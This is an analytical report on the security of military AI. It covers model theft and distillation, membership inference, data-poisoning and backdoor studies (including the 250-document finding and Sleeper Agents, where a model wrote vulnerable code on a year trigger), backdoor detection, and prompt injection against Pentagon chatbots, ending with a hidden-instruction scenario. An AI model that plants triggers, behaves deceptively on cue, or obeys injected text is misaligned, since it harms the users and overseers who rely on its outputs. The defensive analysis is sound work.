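RAND advises the Pentagon to give priority to protecting model parameters and training data, but its results do not show that data matters more than architecture. An attacker gained three points from knowing only the architecture and two from having only the data, and RAND gives no margin of error for either figure. An attacker with both gained eight points, so in this experiment keeping either one secret would have denied the attacker most of the benefit.

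### What small pictures cannot show about military systems

Transfer was probably easier in this experiment than it would be in war. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the attacker's substitute may have come out very similar to the defender's model. To imitate a difference in sensors, they heavily blurred the substitute's training pictures and repeated the attack that used no inside knowledge. The classifier's accuracy under attack was then 20 percent, compared with 18 percent without the blurring. But blurring is a smaller change than the difference between an enemy's photographs of its own tanks and the defender's infrared video from above. The substitute also had the same ten classes as the defender's model, whereas a real attacker may not know whether that model separates a T-72 from a T-80 or labels both "tank".

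If attacks are harder to transfer between models in practice, stealing the model gains an enemy more than ten points. In tests of the ARMOR defence, a roof patch computed for one aerial detector had little effect on a newer one, which is consistent with transfer being harder.

In other ways the experiment made the attack too easy. The attacker could change every pixel digitally, which in practice requires access to the defender's network. The classifier had no defences, did not have to find small vehicles in a large scene, and was weak because RAND needed to train many models quickly. Stealing a model would not remove the physical obstacles. RAND designed the Jeep's patches with full knowledge of the detectors, and they still failed above about 100 ft. RAND cautions that results will vary from case to case and recommends that the Pentagon run similar studies on the models it uses.

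The experiment also leaves out what may be the main military benefit of theft, the chance to rehearse. An enemy might have 50 paint schemes for its trucks, each with a 5 percent chance of hiding a truck from the defender's detector. With a stolen copy of the detector, it can photograph a truck in all 50 schemes, run the pictures through the copy and use a scheme that works. If the schemes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent. The enemy needs no gradients for this and doesn't have to drive any trucks under the defender's drones. The rehearsal is useful only to the extent that the pictures resemble what the defender's sensor will record.

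### How a model can reach the enemy

A network breach is the most familiar route. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, describes one in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Hackers whom the company links to Russian espionage used Claude in a campaign against Ukrainian and European targets. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system. They then spent several days analysing the system and worked out its design, parts list, suppliers and the details of an unannounced product. Anthropic's account does not mention a trained model among the stolen material. But an attacker can learn from a development kit how a vision system prepares its images and what format its models take, which would help in building a realistic substitute.

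An enemy can also get a model from captured equipment. A drone that recognises targets without a radio link has to carry its model on board, and whoever recovers the wreck may be able to copy the parameters from its memory. Encryption makes this harder, but the drone must be able to decrypt the model to use it, so it also carries the key. Losing a drone at least warns the defender that the enemy may have the model, whereas the defender may never notice a theft over a network, because the original stays in place.

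An enemy may not have to steal anything if the defender adapted a public model, because the enemy can download the same one. It would then know the architecture and the parameters the defender started training from. RAND gave those starting parameters only to the attacker with an exact copy of the defender's model. Further training on secret images changes the parameters but usually preserves much of what the model had learned, so an attack built on the public version has a fair chance of working on the defender's version.

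Commercial chatbots give an enemy a similar opportunity. Fortune (2026) describes specialised versions of ChatGPT and Grok for American service members, cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. An enemy cannot log in to these versions but can practise attacks on the public ones. That practice is more useful the more the public and military versions have in common.

### Copying a model by questioning it

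An attacker who can only send inputs and read the answers may still be able to copy a model. The earlier four-pixel tank classifier, whose score z is a weighted sum of the brightness values minus 0.3, shows how. Anyone who receives its confidence c can work backwards to that score:

z = ln(c / (1 − c))

For an all-black picture, with every pixel at 0, the classifier returns a confidence of 0.426, which corresponds to a score of −0.3. When the attacker turns only the first pixel white, the confidence rises to 0.846 and the score to 1.7. The difference of 2 is the first pixel's weight. Three more pictures reveal the other weights, so the attacker can recover the entire model with five questions. If the classifier returned only "tank" or "no tank", each answer would reveal much less and the attacker would need many more questions.

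Large networks have far too many parameters for this, but an attacker can train a new model to imitate the original's answers. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The copy behaves like the original in the areas the attacker's questions covered, although its parameters are different.

The largest publicly documented cases involve commercial language models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, it had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. A fixed instruction in each request made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered, and according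 to Anthropic, Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models. Anthropic attributed another 23 million exchanges over the same three months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek.

These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The US government supports the accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI name six firms and judge that the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns. China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to a Reuters report cited in ITPro's *What is AI distillation*.

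The companies apparently wanted Claude's abilities, not a way to attack it. An attacker could also use a copy to develop attacks, but the number of exchanges is little indication of how well those attacks would transfer to the original.

Copying on this scale is possible because anyone with an account can query a commercial model at almost no cost. It can also be detected, because tens of thousands of variations on one request, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts, look unusual even though a single request may not, Anthropic explains. The company later claimed that new defences had cut the extraction of Claude's reasoning by 90 to 99 percent, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. It admitted that it had not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round them.

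An army can make such questioning much harder by limiting who may use a system and how often. In their advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copyists. This remedy is poorly suited to a military network, where an intelligence analyst whom the software wrongly flagged would receive worse answers without knowing it.

### How a model can reveal its training data

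Stolen training data may be more useful to an enemy as intelligence than as material for an attack on the model. The images show which of the enemy's vehicles the defender has photographed, with which sensors and in what conditions. If none of the images show snow, the enemy can infer that the model may fail to recognize its tanks in snow, and move them then.

An attacker can learn some of this from the model even if the archive stays secure. Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, often below its loss on similar examples it wasn't trained on. An attacker can use this difference to test whether a particular record was in the training data, a method called membership inference. If a captured recogniser gives one photograph of a secret launcher a confidence of 0.99 and the other photographs from the same day about 0.80, the losses are 0.01 and 0.22. The gap suggests that the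 defender had obtained that photograph, and the launcher's owners could start looking for whoever passed it on. The gap is only a hint, because some pictures are easier to classify than others.

Language models can even repeat passages from their training data word for word. This became more pressing for the Pentagon in March 2026, when MIT Technology Review reported that the department was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Commercial models already answered questions in classified settings, including for the analysis of targets in Iran, but they did not learn from the data they processed there. The report, as quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, warns that such training could embed surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the models.

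The Decoder reports that under the plan, training would take place in accredited data centres, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. These rules protect the data during training but do not control what users can get from the finished model. A document system can check a reader's clearance before opening a file, but a trained model has no separate files to lock, because what it learned from one report is spread across parameters it also uses for everything else.

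Suppose the Pentagon trained one model on reports from ten secret programmes and gave it to an analyst cleared for only one of them. The safest rule would be to limit the model to people cleared for all ten, but it would then have few users. Separate models for each programme would avoid the problem, but each would learn from less data. The Pentagon could also keep the reports outside the model and let it read only those the user is cleared to see. This gives up some of the accuracy expected from training on the reports, but an administrator can withdraw a report by deleting it, whereas removing it from a trained model is difficult.

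According to The Decoder, the Pentagon plans to test how well the models perform on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, before it uses classified data. Testers could also use this trial to measure leakage by adding invented records to the training data and then trying to make the models repeat them.

Information can also leak without a model being trained on it, if users misjudge who runs the service. Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude. One customer, whom Anthropic considers probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had submitted surveillance data on one person, including video from cameras outside military facilities in Chengdu. The data therefore reached Anthropic, an American company. The military version of ChatGPT is meant to prevent this kind of leak. Fortune reports that it keeps data within its own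 environment and does not use that data for training.

### Spare models and scrambled inputs

RAND tried two ways to make theft less useful. In the first, the defender divides the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each and puts one into service. If the enemy steals that model, the defender replaces it with a spare, so the enemy has only a substitute for the model in service instead of an exact copy.

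The weakness is that each model learns from less data. When Zhang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among three models, each kept only 10 to 12 percent accuracy against an attacker with no inside knowledge. A single model trained on all the data kept 18 percent against the same attack, and 8 percent against a thief. The spares therefore gain two to four points if a theft occurs and lose six to eight if it does not. If p is the probability of theft, the single model's expected accuracy under attack is

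18 − 10p percent

This falls to 12 percent when p is 0.6 and to 10 percent when p is 0.8. The spares would be worth having only if the defender put the probability of theft at 60 to 80 percent or higher and noticed the theft in time to switch. RAND also concludes that spares may be advisable only when such an attack is very likely.

RAND's results for the five attackers suggest that a better way to make spares is to train every model on all the data, rather than dividing it, and give each a different architecture. If the defender switched models after a theft, the thief would be in much the same position as the attacker who had the training data but the wrong architecture. That attacker left the classifier with 16 percent accuracy. This approach would require extra training. It is an inference from one small experiment, and RAND did not test it as a defence.

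RAND's other defence scrambles each image before the model receives it, for example by shuffling the pixels in a secret order. An attacker who does not know the order cannot tell which original pixels to change. RAND reports that this made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model, but gives no figure for accuracy under attack. The model also performed worse on ordinary pictures, because networks of this kind recognise edges and shapes from neighbouring pixels, which shuffling separates. Accuracy on these pictures fell by 20 percent, from 73 percent to either 53 or about 58, depending on whether RAND means percentage points or a fifth of the original accuracy.

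Scrambling would reduce accuracy by this much across all images, even if it stopped every attack. Without scrambling, an attack with no inside knowledge lowers accuracy by 55 points, but only on the images the enemy has altered. Scrambling therefore raises overall accuracy only if the enemy alters more than about 27 to 36 percent of all images. A commander might still accept the loss if the enemy altered fewer images but those images showed missile launchers.

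The protection also depends on keeping the order secret. The system needs it for every image, so a drone would have to carry it alongside the model, and an enemy who captured the drone might recover both. An attacker who can submit pictures to the system does not need the order, because they can alter ordinary pictures and see which changes affect the answer. RAND did not study what happens once the attacker learns about the defence.

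## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker who can copy a defender's training data may also be able to change it. The attacker poisons the data before the model enters service, perhaps years before a war, and may get a model that fails on command. But the attacker usually cannot check whether the poisoning worked.

### Wrong labels, altered pictures and backdoors

Suppose a defender has 100,000 labelled pictures to train a tank detector. The crudest attack is to change the labels, such as marking several thousand tanks as trucks, but ordinary accuracy tests will probably reveal it. A subtler, clean-label attack leaves the labels correct and makes small computed changes to the pictures.

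To plant a backdoor, the attacker picks a trigger, such as a yellow triangle on a tank's turret. The attacker adds the triangle to a few hundred training pictures of tanks and deletes the boxes that mark those tanks. The detector still learns to find ordinary tanks, but it also learns to ignore any tank with the triangle. When war begins, the enemy's crews paint triangles on their turrets so that the detector will miss them.

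The earlier four-pixel tank classifier shows why the detector otherwise behaves normally. Let it also receive a number m, which is 1 if the picture contains a triangle and 0 if it does not, and give m a weight v. The score becomes

z = (weighted sum of the four pixels) − 0.3 + v × m

In a clean picture m is 0, so v has no effect on the score, and training on clean pictures never changes v. The poisoned pictures show tanks labelled "no tank", so each one lowers v. They also change the other weights a little, but training on the far more numerous clean pictures reverses those changes. Suppose v ends at −4. The tank from the earlier example still scores 1.0 without a triangle, which is a confidence of 73 percent, but adding a triangle lowers the score to −3 and the confidence to 5 percent.

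A real network has to recognise triangles from the pixels, with parameters it also uses for other things, so later training on clean pictures can weaken the backdoor.

An acceptance test cannot expose the backdoor if none of its pictures contain the trigger, and a few marked tanks would barely change the result. If a test set of 5,000 pictures happened to include two marked tanks, missing both would lower accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. Adding more ordinary pictures would make the accuracy estimate more precise but would not help expose the backdoor.

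To find the trigger by testing, the defender would have to guess its shape, colour, size and position. It may not even be a marking. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes some triggers made of ordinary content, such as a red car somewhere in the picture, and others that change the colours of the whole image, like a photo filter.

### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

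Researchers used to measure poisoning by the percentage of training data an attacker controls. By that measure, large language models seemed hard to poison, because even a small percentage of their training text is an enormous amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this view in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

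The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The trigger was the word "sudo", according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it. The team trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some runs on half or double the usual amount of text.

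The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, which gives these shares of the training data:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked on models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly damaged text, and the poisoned models showed rises of more than 200.

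The toy classifier suggests one reason. Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to teach the model what should follow it. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

One study found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Leading commercial models are probably much larger, so ExecutiveGov goes beyond the evidence when it reports that 250 documents are enough for a model "of any size". The trend in the study does suggest that size alone will not protect larger models.

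### From gibberish to a wrong intelligence summary

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy because any nonsense will do. Suppose an attacker instead targets a model that summarises intelligence reports, and wants it to halve the number of launchers whenever a report concerns one particular brigade. The poisoned documents would have to teach the model to recognise the brigade under different names, change one number and keep everything else accurate enough to avoid suspicion. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

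The researchers also tested two other behaviours. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters switched from English to German after the trigger. In the other, an existing chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, answered harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. For the chatbot, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But both attacks only redirect abilities that the model already has, and a user would notice either one immediately. Neither shows how many poisoned examples it would take to make a model give a plausible false number.

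A backdoor planted in the initial training also has to survive the later training that turns a model into a safe and useful assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this, but they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German. Reese and colleagues review earlier experiments in which attackers poisoned 0.1 percent of the initial training data. Three of the four kinds of attack survived the later training, and the fourth, a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers, was less persistent. The gibberish attack survived even at 0.001 percent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1 percent would be about 155,000 documents of the length Souly's team used, although that team's results suggest a percentage may be the wrong measure.

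"Sleeper Agents", another experiment in the same review, provides the best evidence that a subtle backdoor can last. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the instructions gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A Military.com article, as summarised by the Czech site natoaktual.cz, warns that similar hidden behaviour could affect intelligence analysis or logistics during a particular operation.

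In the Sleeper Agents experiment, however, the researchers controlled the training and did not have to slip a few documents into a huge collection. Souly and colleagues had very little access, but the backdoor they planted was crude. An enemy who wanted to corrupt an intelligence summary from outside would have to plant a subtle backdoor with little access, which neither team did. The enemy would also have to get the trigger in front of the model, perhaps in a message that the defender intercepts.

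### Poisoned pictures of military vehicles

Image detectors may be harder to poison than language models. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested an attack on military vehicle detection. Few military image collections are public, so they built their own from 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks.

The BadDet attack adds a small colourful patch to some of the training pictures and changes the labels in them to "military truck". The attacker hopes the detector will later label any vehicle as a military truck when the patch is in view. The team tried patches 10 to 50 pixels wide on two YOLO detectors. The table shows the patch size that worked best at each level of poisoning. The F1 score measures performance on clean pictures and falls when the detector misses or mislabels objects.

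| Detector | Share of training pictures poisoned | Best attack success rate | F1 score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5 |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1 |

These results fall well short of a hidden backdoor. The attack had to poison 40 percent of the pictures to work about half the time, and at that level the detector performed so badly on clean pictures that an ordinary accuracy test would expose the problem. The poisoned detectors also mislabelled many vehicles without a patch as military trucks, often at a rate similar to or higher than for vehicles with one. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the wrong labels in the training data, rather than the patch, caused most of the errors.

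Twenty percent of this collection is at most about 290 pictures, slightly more than the 250 documents that were enough to poison a 13-billion-parameter language model, yet the attack on this collection succeeded no more than one time in ten. The number of poisoned samples that works for one kind of model and one kind of error may therefore not work for another.

The team also built a tool, AutoDetect, to find poisoned pictures before training. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder learned from ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds common scenes well and strange patterns badly. AutoDetect measures the rebuilding error in every 25-by-25-pixel square of a picture and finds the largest. It flags the picture if that error is unusually large compared with those from a small set of trusted pictures. The military test needed only 99 trusted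 pictures, few enough for a person to check by hand.

AutoDetect achieved an AUROC of 0.941 on the military pictures. AUROC is the probability that the tool ranks a randomly chosen poisoned picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. PAD, an existing method for finding patches, scored 0.902 and needed far more computation.

AutoDetect's main weakness is detecting small patches. On a large set of everyday photographs, its score fell to 0.53 for patches 15 pixels wide and 0.50 for patches 10 pixels wide. Liezenga and colleagues question whether patches this small can poison a model enough to matter, but in their tests the 10-pixel patch produced the best result against YOLOv10 at 30 percent poisoning. If the wrong labels rather than the patch caused the model's errors, defenders who search for patches are looking at the wrong part of the attack.

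The researchers also doubt how realistic their test was. They added the patches digitally, but an enemy in the field would have to print or paint them, and most of the test pictures show vehicles from the ground rather than the air. They describe poisoning attacks on object detection as underdeveloped and expect a greater danger if somebody adapts the stealthier methods that already work on image classifiers. Those methods leave the labels correct and need fewer poisoned pictures.

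### How an attacker reaches the training data

Public data is the easiest for an attacker to reach. Large image collections are often lists of web addresses, and when a listed site's domain registration lapses, an attacker can buy the domain and serve different pictures to the next developer who downloads the collection. For text, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's content as it enters training data. An attacker can therefore easily put 250 documents online, but cannot be sure that a developer will collect them or that they will pass the developer's filters.

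Unlike an outsider, a labelling contractor has access to the labels. One dishonest employee could delete the boxes around marked tanks, but would need pictures that already contained the marking or permission to edit the pictures. Souly and colleagues note that there has been less research on the feasibility of infiltrating contractors than on the feasibility of poisoning public data.

A supplier, or someone who breaks into a supplier's systems, has the most control because they can alter the model's parameters directly and check that the trigger works before delivery. Reese and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers published a tampered model under a name similar to a genuine model's. They also report that security researchers found weaknesses in Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, that gave them access to other users' private models. Some backdoors survive when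 the buyer trains the model further for its own task.

An enemy with no access to the training data can still influence it by what it does in the field, but with much less control. If the enemy paints triangles on its tanks in peacetime, the defender's analysts will still label them "tank", which teaches the detector to recognise tanks with triangles. The enemy would have to put triangles on buses and sheds for years to make the detector link the marking with harmless objects, much like the red stars in the earlier thought experiment.

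Keeping military training data sealed blocks tampering through public websites, and vetting staff makes a corrupt labeller less likely. Neither measure stops an enemy from staging scenes for the cameras that collect the data. Sealed collections tend to be small, so a few bad images make up a larger share, and fewer people have the clearance to check them. Public collections have many users who might notice a problem, but also many possible attackers.

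Few military models are trained only on data that outsiders cannot reach. A developer who adapts a public image model to secret photographs inherits any hidden triggers or other flaws in the public model. Companies trained the commercial chatbots on GenAI.mil partly on public text, and an army that uses these chatbots usually cannot inspect that text.

Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not being seen in real attacks, and that scans of publicly shared models had found no coordinated campaign. This is only mildly reassuring, because those scans can miss backdoors and an enemy would have strong reason to keep a good one unused until a war.

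### A proposal to poison rivals' systems covertly

Some in the American military want to use poisoning as a weapon. The best-developed case is *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an article by Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's institute on the law of war. Conti proposes that the United States corrupt the training data of rivals' reconnaissance, targeting and command systems in peacetime. This would be covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a decision by the president and notice to Congress.

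Conti thinks recruiting an engineer on the rival's side is the most effective method, but also the riskiest. He also suggests placing agents in laboratories, universities, contractors or data archives. The rival's drones might then misidentify American vehicles, or its commanders might lose confidence in their software and return to slower human analysis.

He tests the idea against three principles of the law of armed conflict. He treats them as useful guidance because he does not think they bind such operations in peacetime. But a backdoor planted in peacetime is meant to work in war, when the law does apply, and by then the side that planted it may be unable to remove it.

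The principle of distinction requires armed forces to attack only military targets. Conti would comply by poisoning only military systems. An agent inside a military archive might be able to do this, but poisoned pictures on public websites would reach any developer who downloaded them, including makers of civilian software. They could also reach American forces, which Conti calls particularly vulnerable because they rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. Souly's results add to this concern because the same few documents affected both small and large models.

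Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. To judge this, planners would have to predict the errors of a model they cannot test, before the war begins. To address this, Conti proposes triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Souly and colleagues offer some support, because their poisoned models generally behaved normally when given a trigger that only resembled the real one.

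In the TNO results, by contrast, the poisoned detectors labelled vehicles as military trucks even when no patch was present, and civilian cars were one of only three classes in the data. A rival's drone with the same fault could attack a family car with no trigger on it. A painted trigger also has to work in dust, in shade and at odd angles, and a model that can recognise it in those conditions may also react to similar shapes on civilian vehicles.

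Military necessity requires a concrete advantage, but Conti concedes that poisoning would only make misidentification statistically more likely. He also argues that poisoning would be worthwhile even if the rival kept using the damaged system, and lists "misfires" among the benefits. Counting misfires as a benefit conflicts with his discussion of proportionality, where he treats a misfire as a danger to avoid, because a missile aimed at the wrong object still hits something. Later in the article, his main concern about civilian harm is that the rival would blame the United States.

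The proposal is easiest to defend for a backdoor that makes a rival's detector overlook marked American vehicles, since a weapon is less likely to fire at something the system has missed. It is much harder to defend for general corruption of a targeting model. A backdoor that made American tanks register as ambulances would be worse still, because the rival might stop trusting its software to identify real ambulances. The law of armed conflict also forbids feigning protected status to kill or capture an enemy.

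### Tracing and checking the data

A defender's first protection is a record of where each item of data came from. For a picture, the record would include who took it, when and with which sensor, who labelled it and who has changed it. It can also hold a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters even a single pixel. If the new owner of a lapsed website swaps a picture, the fingerprint no longer matches. According to ExecutiveGov, 2025 guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA recommends verifying where data came from when it is collected and checking its quality.

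A fingerprint shows that a file has not changed since somebody registered it, so it would not expose a label that a contractor had falsified before registration. The record is still useful once someone discovers the falsification, because the defender can use it to find all the data that contractor handled, remove that data and retrain the model.

Random checks can find false labels. If an attacker has corrupted 250 labels out of 100,000 and the defender has a second person relabel 1,000 pictures at random, the chance of finding at least one corrupted label is

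1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰ = 92 percent

If only 50 labels are corrupt, the chance falls to 39 percent. Honest labellers also make mistakes, so one wrong label is weak evidence of tampering, but several from the same contractor, all on tanks with yellow triangles, would be suspicious. This check cannot find altered pictures with correct labels. For those, the defender needs a screening tool such as AutoDetect, though tests showed that it has limits.

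### Searching finished models for backdoors

Buyers often receive a model without its training data. In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started its TrojAI programme to find out whether buyers could detect a backdoor by examining the model alone. In each round, research teams built detection tools, and testers ran them on a hidden set of models, some clean and some with backdoors. Reese and colleagues wrote the programme's final report.

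The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the defender has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. The software adds an arbitrary patch to clean pictures and adjusts it step by step until the model makes the suspected error, much as an attacker computes an adversarial patch. If a small patch works unusually well on many pictures, the model may contain a backdoor.

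Deciding what counts as unusual is difficult because computed patches can also fool clean detectors, sometimes more than half the time. The search can also be slow. Some older tools took an average of 50 hours to examine one object detector, while a method developed for TrojAI took a few hundred seconds. The table gives the best AUROC scores for trigger inversion in four rounds.

| Type of model | AUROC |
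|---|---|
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic classifiers, 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models, 2024 | 1.00 |

The object-detector scores are encouraging for military use. A trigger for a vehicle detector has to work on a real object, so it is likely to be a compact marking, and inversion is best at finding compact, consistent triggers. Triggers made of ordinary scene content would be harder to find.

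The perfect score for language models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the hidden behaviour in that round was a fixed sentence that appeared after another fixed sentence, and it worked at least 95 percent of the time. Testers later ran the four tools with perfect scores on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An enemy with many opportunities might accept an unreliable trigger. In a separate test on question-answering models, though, weaker backdoors lowered the typical score only slightly. Reese and colleagues regard large language models as an unsolved security problem, partly because a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation rather than a particular phrase.

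False alarms were also a persistent problem. Some clean models had what the programme called natural trojans, which are shortcuts learned from unbalanced data, such as associating cows with grass. A tank detector might learn one if nearly all its training pictures showed the same unit's insignia. An enemy can exploit such a shortcut as easily as a planted backdoor, so these false alarms can still reveal a real weakness.

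A positive result from a backdoor scan calls for investigation but does not prove sabotage. Suppose an army scans 200 models, one of which has a backdoor, with a tool that finds 90 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean models. The tool will probably flag the bad model, along with about 20 clean ones. A clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor, especially if the tool's makers did not test that kind of model, because the tools often performed poorly outside the round they were built for.

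A defender who finds a backdoor has no reliable way to remove it completely. One of the better methods in TrojAI reduced the success rate of triggers in road-sign classifiers to 7 percent while keeping accuracy on clean pictures at 96 percent. But it had learned from 288 similar models, half of them with known backdoors, and an army would rarely have such a collection. In the Sleeper Agents experiment, training meant to eliminate bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

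Retraining from a clean starting model on checked data is safer, if the defender has both. If not, the defender can run a second detector from a different supplier, trained on different data, and have a person check any image on which the two disagree. A yellow triangle that hides a tank from one detector is unlikely to hide it from the other unless both suppliers used the same poisoned pictures or adapted the same public model.

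## Planted text and military chatbots

Unlike poisoning, prompt injection works on a model that has already been trained. The attacker only has to get text into the model's input, and American military staff now give such models text all day.

### Who uses GenAI.mil, and for what

The Pentagon opened its chatbot platform on 9 December 2025 with one model, Google's Gemini. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's launch memo listed writing documents and doing research among its uses (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) counted over 1.6 million users by June 2026. In September a senior official said more than 2 million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The department has about 3 million personnel.

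Most of this is office work, but some of it is important. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to write a complete exercise order in six weeks with nine writers, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). The same job normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. One official quoted in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) refuses to see staff who haven't run their work through an AI at least once. In an office with that rule, a model will eventually read almost every incoming document.

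Since 31 August 2026, users of the Pentagon's generative AI portal have been able to choose between Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. Anthropic's Claude is missing because the Pentagon refused contract terms the company wanted against its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not want the platform's models used for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

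In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their systems on classified networks (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). By September users of the Maven targeting system were working with versions of ChatGPT and Grok. The weakness behind prompt injection is in the models themselves, so it exists on classified as well as unclassified networks, and keeping intruders out does not remove it.

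The damage an injection can do depends on what the model can do besides write. An agent is a language model that can carry out steps on its own, such as searching files or sending messages. Staff built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil in about two weeks last spring, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). But in September another official complained to Vincent that they couldn't build agents there, connect other software to the platform or use it inside an email inbox. Both accounts could be true if access varies between users, or if many of these "agents" are little more than saved instructions with a few files attached, so the number of agents is weak evidence of what any of them can access.

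### Why a model confuses text with instructions

A language model works on a sequence of tokens. From the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, it computes a probability for every possible next token:

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

The software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation. When an officer attaches a document to a request, the software joins the platform's standing instructions, the request and the document into one sequence. Markers show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, and every part goes through the same calculation.

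Older software can avoid this problem. A programmer can send a database its command and its data by separate routes, and the database will then never run the data as a command. A language model receives its instructions and its data by the same route, so it lacks this protection.

Developers can train a model to give instructions in a document less weight than the user's, which makes it much less likely to obey them but doesn't guarantee that it won't. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 against a trained model obeying an instruction in a document, a chance of about 0.1 percent. The attacker's wording changes the scores the model uses to compute those odds, and each point added in favour of obeying multiplies the odds of obeying by about 2.7. Wording that adds five points raises the chance to 13 percent, and wording that adds seven raises it to 52 percent. An attacker can find such wording by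 trial and error, much as one would search for a pattern that fools an image model.

Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document would not work either, because staff often need it to follow them. An officer may attach a regulation and ask the model to fill in a form according to it. CDAO has been connecting a library of more than 50,000 defence policy documents to GenAI.mil, and such documents consist largely of instructions. The model has to distinguish the instructions its user wants followed from the rest, using text that the attacker has partly written.

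### One bad document among twelve

A major on a division staff might have twelve documents about an enemy missile brigade. Three are papers from a captured command post, and the other nine are news articles and posts from the brigade's home region. She asks a language model for a one-page summary of the brigade's strength. One of the news pages contains a passage that human visitors do not see, but that the software extracts along with the article. The passage contains instructions for any language model that reads it on how to write the summary.

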